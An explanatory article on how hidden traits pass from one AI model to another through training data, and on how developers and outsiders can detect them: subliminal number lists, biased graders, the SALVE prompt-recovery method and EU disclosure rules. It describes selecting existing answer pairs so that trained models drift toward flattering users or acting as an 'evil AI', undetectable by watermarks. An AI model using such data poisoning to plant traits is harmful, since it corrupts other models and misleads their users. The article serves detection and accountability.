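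When graders favored one marked choice at a time, their students made that choice 6.0 to 64.9 percentage points more often than students whose grader had no such preference. Each pair of students had the same starting weights and training settings, so the experiment has the kind of control needed to show that a trait was inherited. It also shows that a grader can pass on a preference without writing any of the training text, much as OpenAI's faulty reward encouraged mentions of goblins.

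When Li and colleagues set a detection threshold using models trained without the marked scores, they detected all eight marked students and wrongly flagged none of 40 other models. Because they tested only 40 such models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 7 per cent. The test also works only if the grader's owner recorded the preferred choices in advance.

### Searching the data and retraining

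A developer that finds an unwanted trait in its own model can search the training data for examples of it, as OpenAI did for creature words. This works best for traits that show up as recognisable words. But finding examples doesn't prove that they caused the trait, and the developer can check only by training the model again without them.

Repeating fine-tuning takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. If a developer has 16 fine-tuning datasets and just one causes the trait, the developer can find it in four rounds by training on half of the remaining candidates each time. The search fails if two datasets each cause the trait. Removing either one changes little because the other still produces the trait, so the developer could wrongly conclude that neither causes it.

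Subliminal traits are harder to find because no single example contains the trait. The Zurich researchers' classifier picked out the panda teacher's list from a pair only about 53 per cent of the time. If the lists are independent and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, adding up the scores over 1,000 lists of each kind would identify the right group about 99 per cent of the time. A filter that judges lists one by one loses this combined evidence. The classifier also needed labelled examples from the biased teacher, which a developer who doesn't know what to look for won't have.

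### Putting a hidden trait into words

In September 2026, Hu and colleagues published a method called SALVE that looks at the whole dataset together and doesn't need to know the trait. It searches for a system prompt under which the original model would have been most likely to write the data. Suppose the teacher wrote its answers under an unknown prompt s*. The average loss under any other prompt s is then

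$$L(s)=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[H(p_{s^*})+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*}\,\|\,p_s)\big]$$

Here x is a question in the dataset, p<sub>s</sub> gives the model's probabilities for answers to x under prompt s, and H measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are. H doesn't depend on s, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when s gives the same probabilities as s*. With enough data, the best-fitting prompt is therefore the one the teacher had.

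Because there are too many possible prompts to try them all, SALVE uses gradient descent to find 128 lists of numbers that stand in for the words of a system prompt and make the data more predictable. It then has the model repeat its system prompt, which turns those numbers into ordinary sentences. At each step, it tries 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts and keeps the four drafts that make a sample of the data most predictable.

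In tests on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. An earlier method that also asked the model to repeat its prompt succeeded in 7 of 20 cases, and seven other methods never succeeded. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the data and proposed prompts, but they were all generic, such as instructions for solving number puzzles.

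The average loss was 0.516 with Qwen's default prompt, 0.437 with SALVE's prompts and 0.410 with the real ones. Compared with the default, SALVE's prompts reduced the loss about three quarters as much as the real prompts did.

SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that hardly changed the student. Two Llama models showed almost no preference after ordinary training, but they did show one when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt or trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers. A developer who trains one student and finds nothing could therefore be wrong to assume the data is safe for another.

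When the researchers mixed neutral lists in with the biased ones, the prompts SALVE found began to name the animal at about the same share of biased lists as the student's preference began to rise. The method was less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal, but a different prompt was selected because it fitted the data better.

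A trait can pass to a model through answers that no biased teacher wrote. Hu and colleagues used a small model to choose, from 740,000 existing pairs of answers, the 25,000 that best fitted an instruction to flatter the user or to be an evil AI. Each pair had a preferred answer, and preference training used the first 20 tokens of both answers. All five models trained on the chosen pairs moved toward the intended trait, including four unrelated to the model that chose the pairs. A watermark would not reveal this influence, because the biased instruction affected only which answers were kept.

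For nearly all of these students, at least one of three SALVE runs produced a prompt from which another model could identify the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never made this possible. However, all the biased datasets were built to carry a trait, and a single prompt may capture only the strongest influence in a mixed commercial dataset. The recovered prompts can also contain invented details. For example, a prompt about flattery included a warning about carbohydrates. Developers can use SALVE to find a trait to test for, but they still need a control student to show that the data caused that trait in a particular student.

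### What developers have to disclose

Records could make much of this tracing unnecessary. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, including models with public weights, to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain and lists providing information about distillation as one of its purposes.

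A provider that trains on synthetic data must name the general-purpose models that generated it if those models are on the market. It must describe any other models it used to generate the data, including its own unreleased ones, and report what it knows about their training data where people need this to exercise their rights. A company that substantially modifies an existing model must name that model but report only the data used for the modification. Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* adds that providers who keep training a released model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change.

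A complete set of summaries would therefore reveal many cases of both descent by weights and descent by outputs. It would show much less about dose, because providers report only the total size of each type of data, such as text or images, within three very broad ranges, and don't have to give the share from each source. AI-written pages that a crawler collected would probably appear only under the names of their websites, and providers don't have to list smaller websites.

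The EU's AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five published summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. That was before fines were possible, so it is weak evidence about how well the rule works now.

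Developers also publish model cards, which are voluntary descriptions of a model and its training. These vary far more than the EU summaries should. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in which only 44.2 per cent of models had a card. The cards for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 don't name the models that generated their synthetic data. The EU template would require those names for models on the market. Nvidia and the Allen Institute go further and publish the data itself, which is much more useful than a summary for tracing a trait.

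### What an outsider can find out

An outsider can check whether two models share a trait and look for signs that one descends from the other without a developer's help. Testing for a watermark is harder because it requires the secret key. Anthropic has promised a public detector for Claude's text, but running an ordinary detector on a student model's answers worked poorly when Sander and colleagues tried it in 2024.

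An outsider can also fine-tune an open base model on the suspected teacher's answers and compare it with a control student. If only the first student acquires the trait, the teacher's answers can pass it on. The experiment can't show that a commercial model with secret training data acquired the trait this way, because it might have come from somewhere else.

Olmo 3 is one of the few models that an outsider could retrain to test where a trait came from, because the Allen Institute publishes the model's training data and recipe. A university with enough chips could replace the midtraining text from Alibaba's QwQ with reasoning from another source, repeat the midtraining and later stages, and see which of QwQ's habits disappear.
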